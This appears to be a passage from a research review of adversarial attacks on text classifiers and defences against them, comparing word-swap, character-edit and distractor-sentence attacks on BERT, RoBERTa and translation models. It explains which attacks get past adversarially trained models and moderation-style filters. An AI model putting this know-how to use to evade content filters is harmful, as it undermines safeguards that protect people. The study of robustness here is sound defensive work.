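| BERT, ordinary | 33.43 | 7.78 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T | 34.25 | 10.74 | 13.18 |
| BERT, A2T-MLM | 32.17 | 9.12 | 11.14 |
| BERT, back-translation | 0.39 | 6.02 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.01 | 0.35 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.45 | 0.43 | −1.01 |

A2T raised the score in every comparison, but only BERT on IMDB gained much. The differences between datasets mostly reflect length, because ten words make up much more of a single sentence from Movie Reviews than of a long IMDB review.

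A higher AOPC need not mean a better explanation. If each adjective in the example above added 4 to the score instead of 1, the confidences would be 100.0%, 100.0%, 98.2% and 50.0%, and the AOPC would fall to about 13. The new classifier would give the same labels and depend on the same words in the same order. Its AOPC would be lower only because it is so confident that removing one or two adjectives barely changes its confidence. A2T could therefore have raised BERT's AOPC on IMDB just by making BERT less confident. The scores also fit poorly with the idea that A2T teaches a model to rely less on single words, because deleting the ten most important words should then have lowered its confidence less.

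RoBERTa's scores look more like a fault in the measurement than a property of the model. A score of 0.01 on Movie Reviews means that deleting up to ten words that LIME marked as important from a single sentence left the average confidence almost unchanged. Deleting words at random would probably change it more. BERT trained with back-translation has the same problem on Movie Reviews, although its accuracy there is within 0.3 points of ordinary BERT's. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT, but LIME may have picked the wrong words.

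Even a reliable AOPC would measure only whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, so a person might still find the listed words confusing. The expectation that robust models are easier to understand comes from image classifiers. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that in other kinds of data, robust features need not match patterns that people perceive, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

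### Neurons and parts of speech

Altinisik and colleagues used linguistic correlation analysis to investigate why PGD-AT, which shifts word vectors during training, had improved accuracy. The method ranks neurons by how closely their activity is associated with a linguistic property, such as whether a word is an adjective.

The researchers considered sentiment unsuitable for analyzing single words because the same word can appear in positive and negative reviews. Instead, they trained new BERT models to label parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text. For each part of speech, they listed the test words that most activated the five top-ranked neurons and counted how many of those words had that part of speech.

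| Part of speech | Ordinary BERT | LDS | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| Comparative adjective | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| Modal verb | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Past-tense verb | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Third-person singular verb | 4 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Adverb | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
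| Verb ending in "-ing" | 10 of 12 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 15 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training produces more focused neurons. Across all eight rows, PGD-AT matched 48 of 73 words and ordinary BERT matched 33 of 71, which supports their conclusion. But the counts are very small. If each word were an independent draw, chance would produce a gain as large as the one on adjectives about once in 45 tries, and a loss as large as the one on past-tense verbs once in 252. The words in each cell aren't independent, though, because they come from the same five neurons.

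The word lists suggest that adversarial training may have changed how the model represents the past tense. The top neurons responded to "restored", "bothered" and "began" in ordinary BERT, but to "expire", "become" and "exist" in the PGD-AT model. A neuron that is active for present-tense verbs and inactive for past-tense ones could still help to identify the past tense, but this counting method would not include it.

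Altinisik and colleagues also predicted the labels using only the ten top-ranked neurons. The scores were 34.2% for ordinary BERT, 38.6% for LDS and 35.3% for PGD-AT. They call the scores of the two adversarially trained models "significantly higher", but PGD-AT scored 1.1 points above ordinary BERT, and they don't report a significance test or the variation between runs.

The results also fit poorly with the explanation that more focused neurons caused the better accuracy. LDS gained four times as much as PGD-AT on this test, but it lost sentiment accuracy on two of the four datasets, while PGD-AT improved on all four. The analysed models also label parts of speech, so their neurons are at best indirect evidence about the sentiment classifiers. Linking the two would require measuring neurons and accuracy in the same models.

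### Perturbations that a person can read

Since a shifted word vector usually matches no word, nobody can read off what the training is teaching the model to withstand. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) addressed this by allowing shifts only in directions that lead to real words. They write the shift of the word at position $t$ as

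$$r^{(t)} = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}$$

where $d_k^{(t)}$ is an arrow of length 1 from the word towards its neighbour $k$, and the sum covers the nearest ten words. The gradient gives the weights $\alpha_k^{(t)}$ that raise the loss most. The largest weight then shows which replacement the shift most resembles. On IMDB, the restriction cost no accuracy: the error rate was 6.08%, against 6.12% for unrestricted shifts.

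In one positive review, the largest shift under restricted training moved "better" towards "worse". Unrestricted training on the same review moved the end-of-text marker in a direction whose closest match was "Analyze", which is uninformative. In a grammatical error detection task, the restricted shift moved the wrongly used "practise" towards the correct word, "play".

Reading the shifts also reveals a problem. The review with "better" keeps its positive label during training, so the model learns to ignore part of the difference between "better" and "worse". This is likely with ordinary word vectors, because the vectors of opposites are often close together.

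Sato and colleagues also made some of the word replacements that the shifts suggested. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the trained model's answer from negative to positive. This is direct evidence that the answer depended on a word with no sentiment, although it doesn't show why. The visualisations are weaker evidence than such tests, since each shift can combine ten directions and the visualisation shows only one.

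In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) made the shifts easier to read by projecting each one onto the direction of the nearby word it matches best. They also discarded small shifts, so only a few words per text change.

### Overlapping features

More recently, researchers have asked whether adversarial examples arise from how networks store information. In this research, a feature is a direction in a network's internal space that represents some property of the input, such as being written in French. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than its space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

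When features overlap, activating one partly activates others. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to the reading of a target feature because they overlap with it. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large by raising many overlapping features slightly. For example, if 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ to the target's reading, even though the property it represents is absent.

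Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them and generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap between features. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the one without adversarial training.

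Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, removed the overlap between features by giving a small classifier as many internal dimensions as classes, and found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. They also suggest that examples made against one model often fool another because the two models arrange their features similarly. In their tests, 98% of attacks transferred when the training data forced different networks into nearly the same arrangement, compared with 5% when the arrangement was free to vary. They conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

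In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap because the network drops features that an attack can easily disturb, which leaves fewer to store. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those settings. The design makes this outcome likely, however, because storing a feature that the attack can overwhelm does little to improve the reconstruction. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack could change the input by several times the largest value of a weak feature.

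In larger networks nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned set. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust image classifiers more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which they take as a sign of less overlap between features. They could not change the overlap directly, so they could not test whether it caused the vulnerability.

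In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can increase or decrease the number of features a network uses. They count "effective features" as $F = e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the features' shares of total activity. Four equally active features give $F = 4$, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity, $F$ is close to 1. Adversarial training raised this count by up to 100% in image classifiers with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% in those with ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. If the same pattern holds for text, a large model such as BERT that sorts reviews into two classes should gain features from adversarial training.

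The closest comparison on text uses a language model, which predicts the next word, rather than a classifier. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens of web text, once normally and once with shifted word vectors. Both versions were over 99% accurate on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The version trained with shifted vectors had 26% fewer active features at the relevant words, 1,196 against 1,612.

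Fewer features did not always mean a simpler mechanism. Elimadi also looked for circuits, sets of internal connections that reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the network receives misleading input. The table gives the smallest tested number of connections, out of 32,491, that recovered each share of the behaviour.

| Share recovered | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
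| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust version's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust models and with a different training corpus. This is better evidence than a count of features because it comes from intervening in the computation, but it concerns only one small model and one narrow task. The robust version performed much worse on a second task, comparing years, so its smaller circuit there could simply reflect weaker ability.

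Feature counts also depend on how stable the autoencoders used to extract the features are. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that minor adversarial changes to the input reduced the overlap between the dominant features before and after the change by 73% in the worst-affected layer. Major changes reduced it by 95%. Part of this drop may come from the underlying model, which can also behave differently on an altered input. But a difference between two models' features could partly come from the autoencoders.

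Researchers have also intervened inside text classifiers, though not to study the effects of adversarial training. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) searches toxicity classifiers for the parts that attacks exploit. It uses activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the answer. This identified a set of vulnerable attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Switching off these heads improved accuracy on adversarial examples and preserved it on ordinary text. Running the same procedure before and after adversarial training would show whether the training weakens those heads or protects the classifier in some other way.

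## Does training on one word-swapping attack protect against others?

Someone trying to get an abusive post past a filter is unlikely to use the exact attack the filter was trained on, so protecting against unseen attacks matters more in practice than protecting against the training attack. Word-swapping attacks are a good place to start because they differ mainly in where they find their substitutes. If training teaches a model which words are interchangeable, it should protect best against attacks that take their substitutes from the same source as the training attack.

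### Where the attacks find their words

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), uses the same counter-fitted embedding as A2T, the attack that Yoo and Qi trained with, but searches more widely. It considers a word's 50 nearest neighbours instead of 20 and accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.7 instead of 0.8. BAE and A2T-MLM take replacement words from BERT's predictions, and PWWS takes them from WordNet.

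PSO uses HowNet, which labels each sense of a word with sememes, the smallest units of meaning. According to *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), HowNet describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. PSO replaces a word with another whose sememes match, even if the two are not synonyms.

If protection depends on where an attack gets its replacement words, A2T training should help most against TextFooler, and A2T-MLM training should help most against BAE. Neither should help much against PWWS or PSO.

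### Results for A2T training

Yoo and Qi ran each attack from scratch on 1,000 test texts. The table shows each attack's success rate (%) against BERT, first with ordinary training and then with A2T training.

| Attack | Source of words | IMDB | Movie Reviews | Yelp | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Counter-fitted embedding | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
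| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embedding | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| A2T-MLM | BERT's predictions | 76.6 → 61.7 | 37.7 → 33.2 | 47.1 → 42.5 | 77.9 → 76.7 |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | HowNet | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

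Training with A2T helped a lot against A2T itself on every dataset. It also helped against all the other attacks on IMDB, but on the other datasets this benefit was mostly small. Yoo and Qi report that A2T and A2T-MLM training lowered the success of TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO in all but five cases, or 59 of 64 if RoBERTa is included. But many of those reductions are only a point or two, which could be chance with 1,000 texts.

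Training on one attack can make a model easier to fool with another. In the largest of the five exceptions, A2T-MLM training on Yelp raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 55.9% to 67.7%.

Among IMDB, Yelp and Movie Reviews, A2T training clearly helped against TextFooler only on IMDB. This is odd, because both attacks take their replacement words from the same embedding. The reason may be the share of words that TextFooler changes. A2T can change at most 10% of a text's words. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler changed an average of 6.1% of the words to fool BERT on IMDB, 13.9% on Yelp and 16.7% on Movie Reviews. A typical TextFooler example is therefore within A2T's limit on IMDB but over it on the other two datasets. Repeating the training with a looser limit would test this explanation.

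### Old examples and fresh attacks

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained model on 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it labelled 93.96% of the TextFooler examples correctly. But when they ran TextFooler afresh against the same model, the attack succeeded 66.0% of the time.

The 93.96% is the share of a fixed set of altered texts that the model gets right, while the 66.0% is the share of reviews for which a new search, guided by the trained model's answers, finds an altered version that fools it. Suppose a review has a thousand permitted versions and ten of them fool the old model. Training might correct all ten, giving the model a perfect score when those examples are replayed. But if an eleventh version fools the new model, a new search can still succeed by finding it.

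Scores on replayed examples also need a different baseline. Ordinary BERT scores 0% on this set only because Yoo and Qi chose texts that had fooled it. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how well an undefended model would do. They attacked a BERT model, then fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same data, changing only the random seed. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, in per cent.

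| Model | Replayed examples | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| BERT, second seed | 76.64 | 1.64 |
| BERT, third seed | 76.23 | 2.46 |

Changing the random seed raised accuracy on replayed examples by about 73 points but didn't help against a fresh attack. The A2T-trained model's 93.96% is therefore better compared with about 76% than with 0%, although the two groups used different test texts. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the reseeded models got about 45% of the replayed examples right, while the A2T-trained model got 57.56% right on Movie Reviews, which also consists of single sentences.

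Replayed examples are still useful for testing how a model would fare against an attacker who cannot query it and has to prepare the attack on a similar model.

Fresh attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences under the same limits on attackers. One of these, SAFER, makes many copies of a text with random synonyms and combines the model's answers. With SAFER, BERT kept an accuracy of 31.8% under TextFooler on AG News when Li and colleagues averaged the scores for the copies, and 78.6% when they counted each copy's answer as a vote. The votes are almost unanimous, so changing one word usually leaves the result unchanged, and the attack's search gets no guidance on which changes help. Adversarial examples that the search misses may still exist, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging.

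### Back-translation and a second laboratory

Altinisik and colleagues also ran fresh attacks on BERT and got quite different results. These are the attacks' success rates on IMDB, in per cent. SSMBA and back-translation are training methods that don't use an attack.

| Training | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 59.5 | 68.8 | 46.4 | 63.8 |
| A2T | 86.5 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 35.3 | 59.5 |
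| A2T-MLM | 65.3 | 43.7 | 52.5 | 35.4 | 49.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 72.8 | 49.4 | 57.9 | 30.2 | 52.6 |
| SSMBA | 81.3 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 41.8 | 61.0 |
| Back-translation | 45.9 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 41.6 |

A2T training made TextFooler more successful. It also protected against A2T less well than A2T-MLM training, BERT-Attack training or back-translation did. It cut A2T's success by 14%, compared with 70% in Yoo and Qi's experiments, so something in the procedure evidently worked less well here. That weakens the evidence that A2T training makes a model more vulnerable to TextFooler.

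The increase of 5.9 points could also be chance. Si and colleagues tested three copies of ordinary RoBERTa that differed only in their seeds, and their accuracy on IMDB under fresh PWWS attacks was 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. Two single models can easily differ by five points, and Altinisik and colleagues do not report how much their results varied between runs.

Back-translation cut TextFooler's success rate by almost 35 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of IMDB reviews, which makes it easier for a translation system to produce good and varied rewrites. On the single sentences of Movie Reviews, back-translation lowered the average attack success rate only from 62.0% to 56.5%, about the same as A2T training (56.1%).

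Yoo and Qi found a smaller benefit from back-translation, which lowered A2T's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%. Training on A2T lowered it to 12.7%. Both groups found that back-translation helps on long reviews, but their results differ on whether it protects better than training on an attack.

Mixup is another method that needs no attack. It blends the internal vectors of two training texts, and their labels in the same proportion, so the model should rate a blend of 70% positive review and 30% negative review as 70% positive. Si and colleagues tested two versions on RoBERTa. Under fresh TextFooler attacks on IMDB, ordinary RoBERTa was 6.4% accurate, and training on TextFooler examples raised this to 12.5%. Mixup alone raised it to 21.1% or 22.3%, depending on the version, and combining one version with the adversarial examples raised it to 51.8%.

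These gains have not proved reliable. BERT trained with mixing alone had less than 3% accuracy under TextFooler in both versions. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a BERT model trained on adversarial examples had 19.0% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, whether or not the training also used mixing.

### Does protection follow the source of the words?

The table gives the average cut in each attack's success rate, relative to ordinary training, across Yoo and Qi's two models and four datasets.

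| Training | TextFooler | BAE | PWWS | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 7% | 8% | 6% | 28% |
| A2T-MLM | 3% | 22% | 4% | 23% |

The results for A2T-MLM training fit the hypothesis fairly well. In all eight comparisons, it reduced the success of BAE, which also uses BERT's predictions, by more than it reduced the success of TextFooler or PWWS. The results for A2T training don't fit, because it helped about as little against TextFooler, which uses the same embedding as A2T, as it did against BAE and PWWS. In four of the eight comparisons, A2T-MLM training even gave more protection against TextFooler than A2T training did.

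PSO is the hardest case to explain, because it draws on a database that neither training attack uses, yet training on either one made it much less successful. PSO may simply be so weak on long texts that a small improvement in the model can be enough to stop it. On IMDB and Yelp, it fooled the ordinarily trained models less than half the time, and A2T training cut its success by 35% to 63%. On Movie Reviews and sentence pairs, whose texts are short, it succeeded more than 80% of the time and lost only 3% to 10% of that success. Li and colleagues left PSO out of their benchmark because it was slow and performed poorly with a limited number of queries.

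A2T training reduced the success rate of PWWS by about a fifth, and this can't be because PWWS is a weak attack, since it fooled ordinary BERT on IMDB 87.5% of the time. Although PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet and A2T takes them from an embedding tuned for synonyms, the two sources may list many of the same words. Both should suggest "film" for "movie", for example.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on three defences that rely on a list of synonyms. SAFER substitutes synonyms at random, while DNE and ASCC train on blends of a word's vector with those of its synonyms. Li and colleagues first gave each defence the attacker's own list, taken from a counter-fitted embedding, and then a different list, taken from ordinary word vectors. The table gives percentage accuracy on AG News under fresh attacks. TextBugger is a second attack that takes its synonyms from the attacker's list.

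| Defence | TextFooler, same list | TextFooler, different list | TextBugger, same list | TextBugger, different list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.1 | – | 23.5 |
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Every defence did worse with a different list of substitute words, but kept between a quarter and two-thirds of its improvement over ordinary BERT. This is the best evidence that the source of the words matters, because nothing else about the defence or the attack changed.

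However, the lists were fairly similar. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. The protection might have been weaker if the lists had overlapped less.

Bouri and Saoud note that most defences with a certificate assume access to the attacker's synonyms, which a real attacker has no reason to provide. Their own results may show how this assumption can make protection look more general than it is. One such defence kept 75.9% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS, 76.0% under a genetic attack and 75.9% under PSO. Bouri and Saoud describe the three attacks as using different sources of synonyms, but their settings also specify a word's eight nearest neighbours in a single embedding. If all three attacks had searched the same neighbours, we would expect such similar figures.

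### Training on rewritten reviews

Protection should be weakest between attacks that produce very different texts. In *CAT-Gen*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this with an attack that rewrites a product review as if it were about another kind of product, for example by changing "amazing knife" to "amazing case". A text generator produces a version for each of the other product categories, and the attack keeps the one that raises the classifier's loss most.

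They added examples from one attack at a time to the training data of a small convolutional network, then tested it on 1,000 other examples from each attack. The genetic attack in the table takes its replacement words from a counter-fitted embedding, as TextFooler does. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Examples added to training | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on genetic attack | Tested on CAT-Gen |
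|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| TextFooler | 89.5 | 88.6 | 52.7 |
| Genetic attack | 86.4 | 94.6 | 51.2 |
| CAT-Gen | 84.4 | 83.4 | 92.5 |

Training on TextFooler examples helped slightly more against the genetic attack than against TextFooler itself, which is consistent with the two attacks' shared source. Training on examples from either of these word-swapping attacks helped little against CAT-Gen, and training on CAT-Gen examples did not help against word swaps.

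All the test examples are replayed, though. Wang and colleagues simply retrained the network in the first row, and it already gets more than 80% of the word-swapped texts right, so there is little room for improvement.

The 92.5% is also hard to interpret because the original classifier got all these test examples wrong and there are only two labels. A network that learned to recognise the generator's style could score well by reversing the answer it would otherwise give. Running CAT-Gen against the retrained network would help rule this out.

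### Rare words as a shared weakness

Attacks with different sources may also exploit the same weakness. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, suggest that models handle uncommon word sequences badly and that attacks succeed by producing them. They score a text by how often, on average, its sequences of $n$ words occur in the training data:

$$\text{score} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m}$$

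Here $m$ is the number of such sequences in the text, and $c_1$ to $c_m$ are their counts in the training set. An attack can lower the score without using a rare word. In one example, "stunning" replaces "impressed" in "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" occurs 22 times in the training set and "impressed" only 6, but neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" occurs there.

Lu and colleagues ran six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and PSO, against three kinds of network on IMDB and AG News. The score for word pairs fell in 93.5% of the adversarial examples. Any substitution would be expected to lower the score somewhat, because people tend to write common phrases. But they also tested random substitutions, and found that models did worse on those that lowered the score than on those that raised it.

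They then trained models directly on rare sequences. They started with a method that blends the vectors of a word's synonyms and uses the gradient to find the most damaging blend. They replaced the gradient with word-pair counts, so training favoured the synonyms that made the rarest pairs, regardless of how they affected the model. On IMDB, average accuracy under three attacks was 10.7% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient and 69.3% with the counts. On AG News, the figures were 59.1%, 86.1% and 85.5%.

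This could explain why A2T training helps against PWWS on IMDB, since both attacks would expose the model to uncommon sequences. It might also explain some of the failures of A2T-MLM training. BERT predicts words that are likely in their context, so its substitutes should be less rare, and a model trained on them would learn less about rare words. That fits BERT on Yelp, where A2T-MLM training made TextFooler and PWWS more successful, but not RoBERTa on IMDB, where it lowered TextFooler's success from 95.2% to 72.9%, compared with 82.4% after A2T training. All the defences Lu and colleagues compared used the same set of substitutes, so their experiment doesn't test whether the protection extends to substitutes from other sources.

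### Larger models

Most of these experiments use versions of BERT and RoBERTa with little more than 100 million parameters. Turbal and colleagues ran TextFooler and A2T against models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and found that size alone gave no clear protection. Across three datasets of biased or hateful text, the average success rate of the two attacks ranged from 44% to 49% against ordinarily fine-tuned BERT and from 40% to 59% against Phi-2, the largest model.

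One study's main comparison of adversarial training covers only BERT under A2T, so it doesn't test protection against a different attack in a larger model. Even for BERT, the results were mixed. After training on all three tasks in sequence, A2T's success rate on gender-bias texts was 26.4% with adversarial training and 33.1% without it. On hate speech, the first task, the rates were 25.3% with it and 21.6% without.

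## Does protection carry over from swapped words to misspellings and added sentences?

An attacker can misspell words or add a sentence instead of swapping words, and there is no obvious reason why learning which words are interchangeable would help a model resist either. Two 2017 experiments tested whether training on one kind of change protects against another, and in both the protection was narrow.

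### Spelling noise in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, studied systems that build up each word from its letters. They used five kinds of noise:

- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word, so "noise" becomes "nosie".
- Middle scrambles all the letters except the first and last.
- Full scrambles the whole word.
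- Typo replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so "noise" becomes "noide".
- Natural replaces words with real mistakes, which came from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays.

They trained a separate model for each kind of noise, using a noisy copy of the training set, then tested every model on all five kinds. The table gives the French-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

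| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Middle | Full | Typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Middle | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Full | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Typo | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
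| Full, typo and natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Each model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on. Training on full scrambles also protected against the two milder scrambles, but not the other way round. Protection did not carry over between scrambles, typos and natural errors. Models trained on any of the three scrambles handled typos worse than models trained on clean text, and the same happened in German and Czech.

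The model's weights suggest why. Each filter in the first layer takes six letters at a time and computes a weighted sum, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_6x_6$, where $x_i$ stands for the letter in position $i$. If all the weights are equal, the order of the letters doesn't affect the sum. Belinkov and Bisk measured how much the weights varied within each filter and found by far the least variation in the model trained on full scrambles. That model had learned to ignore letter order, which is enough to handle a scramble. But "noide" contains a different letter from "noise", and a model that can't use letter order has less information for identifying the word when a letter is wrong.

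They also built a model that averages a word's letters, so letter order doesn't affect its output. Trained only on clean text, it scored 34.26 on scrambled French, the same as on clean French, but only 4.27 on typos.

Training a model on a mix of full scrambles, typos and natural errors protected it against all three, but lowered its score on clean text by 5.6 points. Leaving out one kind of noise removed most of the protection against it. A model trained on only full scrambles and typos, for example, scored 18.71 on natural errors, barely above the 17.42 of the model trained on clean text.

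Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the natural errors in German to see what the artificial noise had missed. About a third were phonetic, such as spelling a word as it sounds, and another third left out letters. None of the artificial kinds of noise is designed to produce either. The score of 36.00 after training on natural errors probably overstates what that model learned, though, because the training and test errors came from the same list and some misspellings appeared in both.

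Better artificial noise helps more. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on a mix of four kinds of noise, including inserted letters, recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors. On German text with as many natural errors as possible, the score rose from 12.49 to 23.34. But the same mix made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of noisy text from Reddit. Training on artificial errors can therefore give some protection against human ones if the two overlap enough.

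### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. Their attack, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but isn't one:

1. It changes the question's meaning by replacing some words with opposites and some names with similar names. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
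2. It picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, such as "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. People correct the grammar, and other people discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

The attack adds the sentence to the end of the paragraph. If several versions of the sentence survive the last step, it tries each one and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The attack lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

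Jia and Liang then generated a distractor for every training example, skipping the human corrections, and retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on both the original and altered paragraphs. They also wrote a modified attack that takes its fake answers from a different list ("Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person) and puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph.

| Test | Ordinary training | With AddSent examples |
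|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered almost all the performance the model had lost to AddSent, but almost none of what it lost to the modified version. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The modified version changed both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so the scores don't show how much each shortcut contributed. Moving the distractor while keeping the usual fake answers would have separated the two effects.

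Running AddSent again did not reveal this problem, even though it selected distractors for the retrained model. The attack failed because all the candidate sentences had the same position and drew on the same set of names, both of which could be changed with a few lines of code.

Distractors also exploit a different weakness from synonym swaps. They work when a model fails to react to a change that should matter, such as "NBC" for "ABC", while synonym swaps work when it reacts to a change that shouldn't. Making a model less sensitive to changed words could therefore make distractors more effective, so there is reason to doubt that word-swap training would protect against them.

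### From swapped words to changed characters

Most current classifiers split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelled word usually breaks into several unfamiliar pieces. For the model, a misspelled "beautiful" may be less similar to the original than "gorgeous" is. Two studies from 2024 tested whether training on swapped words helps against such changes.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that inserts, deletes or replaces single characters, including spaces. It first puts a space at each position to find where a change most disrupts the model's output. It then tries every available character at the 20 most sensitive positions, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats the process.

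They trained BERT on single sentences from film reviews, against either Charmer or TextGrad, a word-swapping attack that uses the model's gradients. The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent. Charmer could make only one edit per sentence in this test.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Charmer's success rate | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
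| Charmer | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| TextGrad | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Training on character edits gave no protection against word swaps from TextFooler, or vice versa. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report that TextGrad training weakens a model against character edits, but the effect they measured (3.32 points) is smaller than the spread between runs (4.87 points).

The paper also describes the effect of Charmer training on clean accuracy as minimal, although accuracy fell by about five points. Some of that loss may come from a difference in training schedule. The adversarially trained models had only one epoch, and the baseline without adversarial training has the same accuracy as the publicly released BERT model used in the paper's other experiments.

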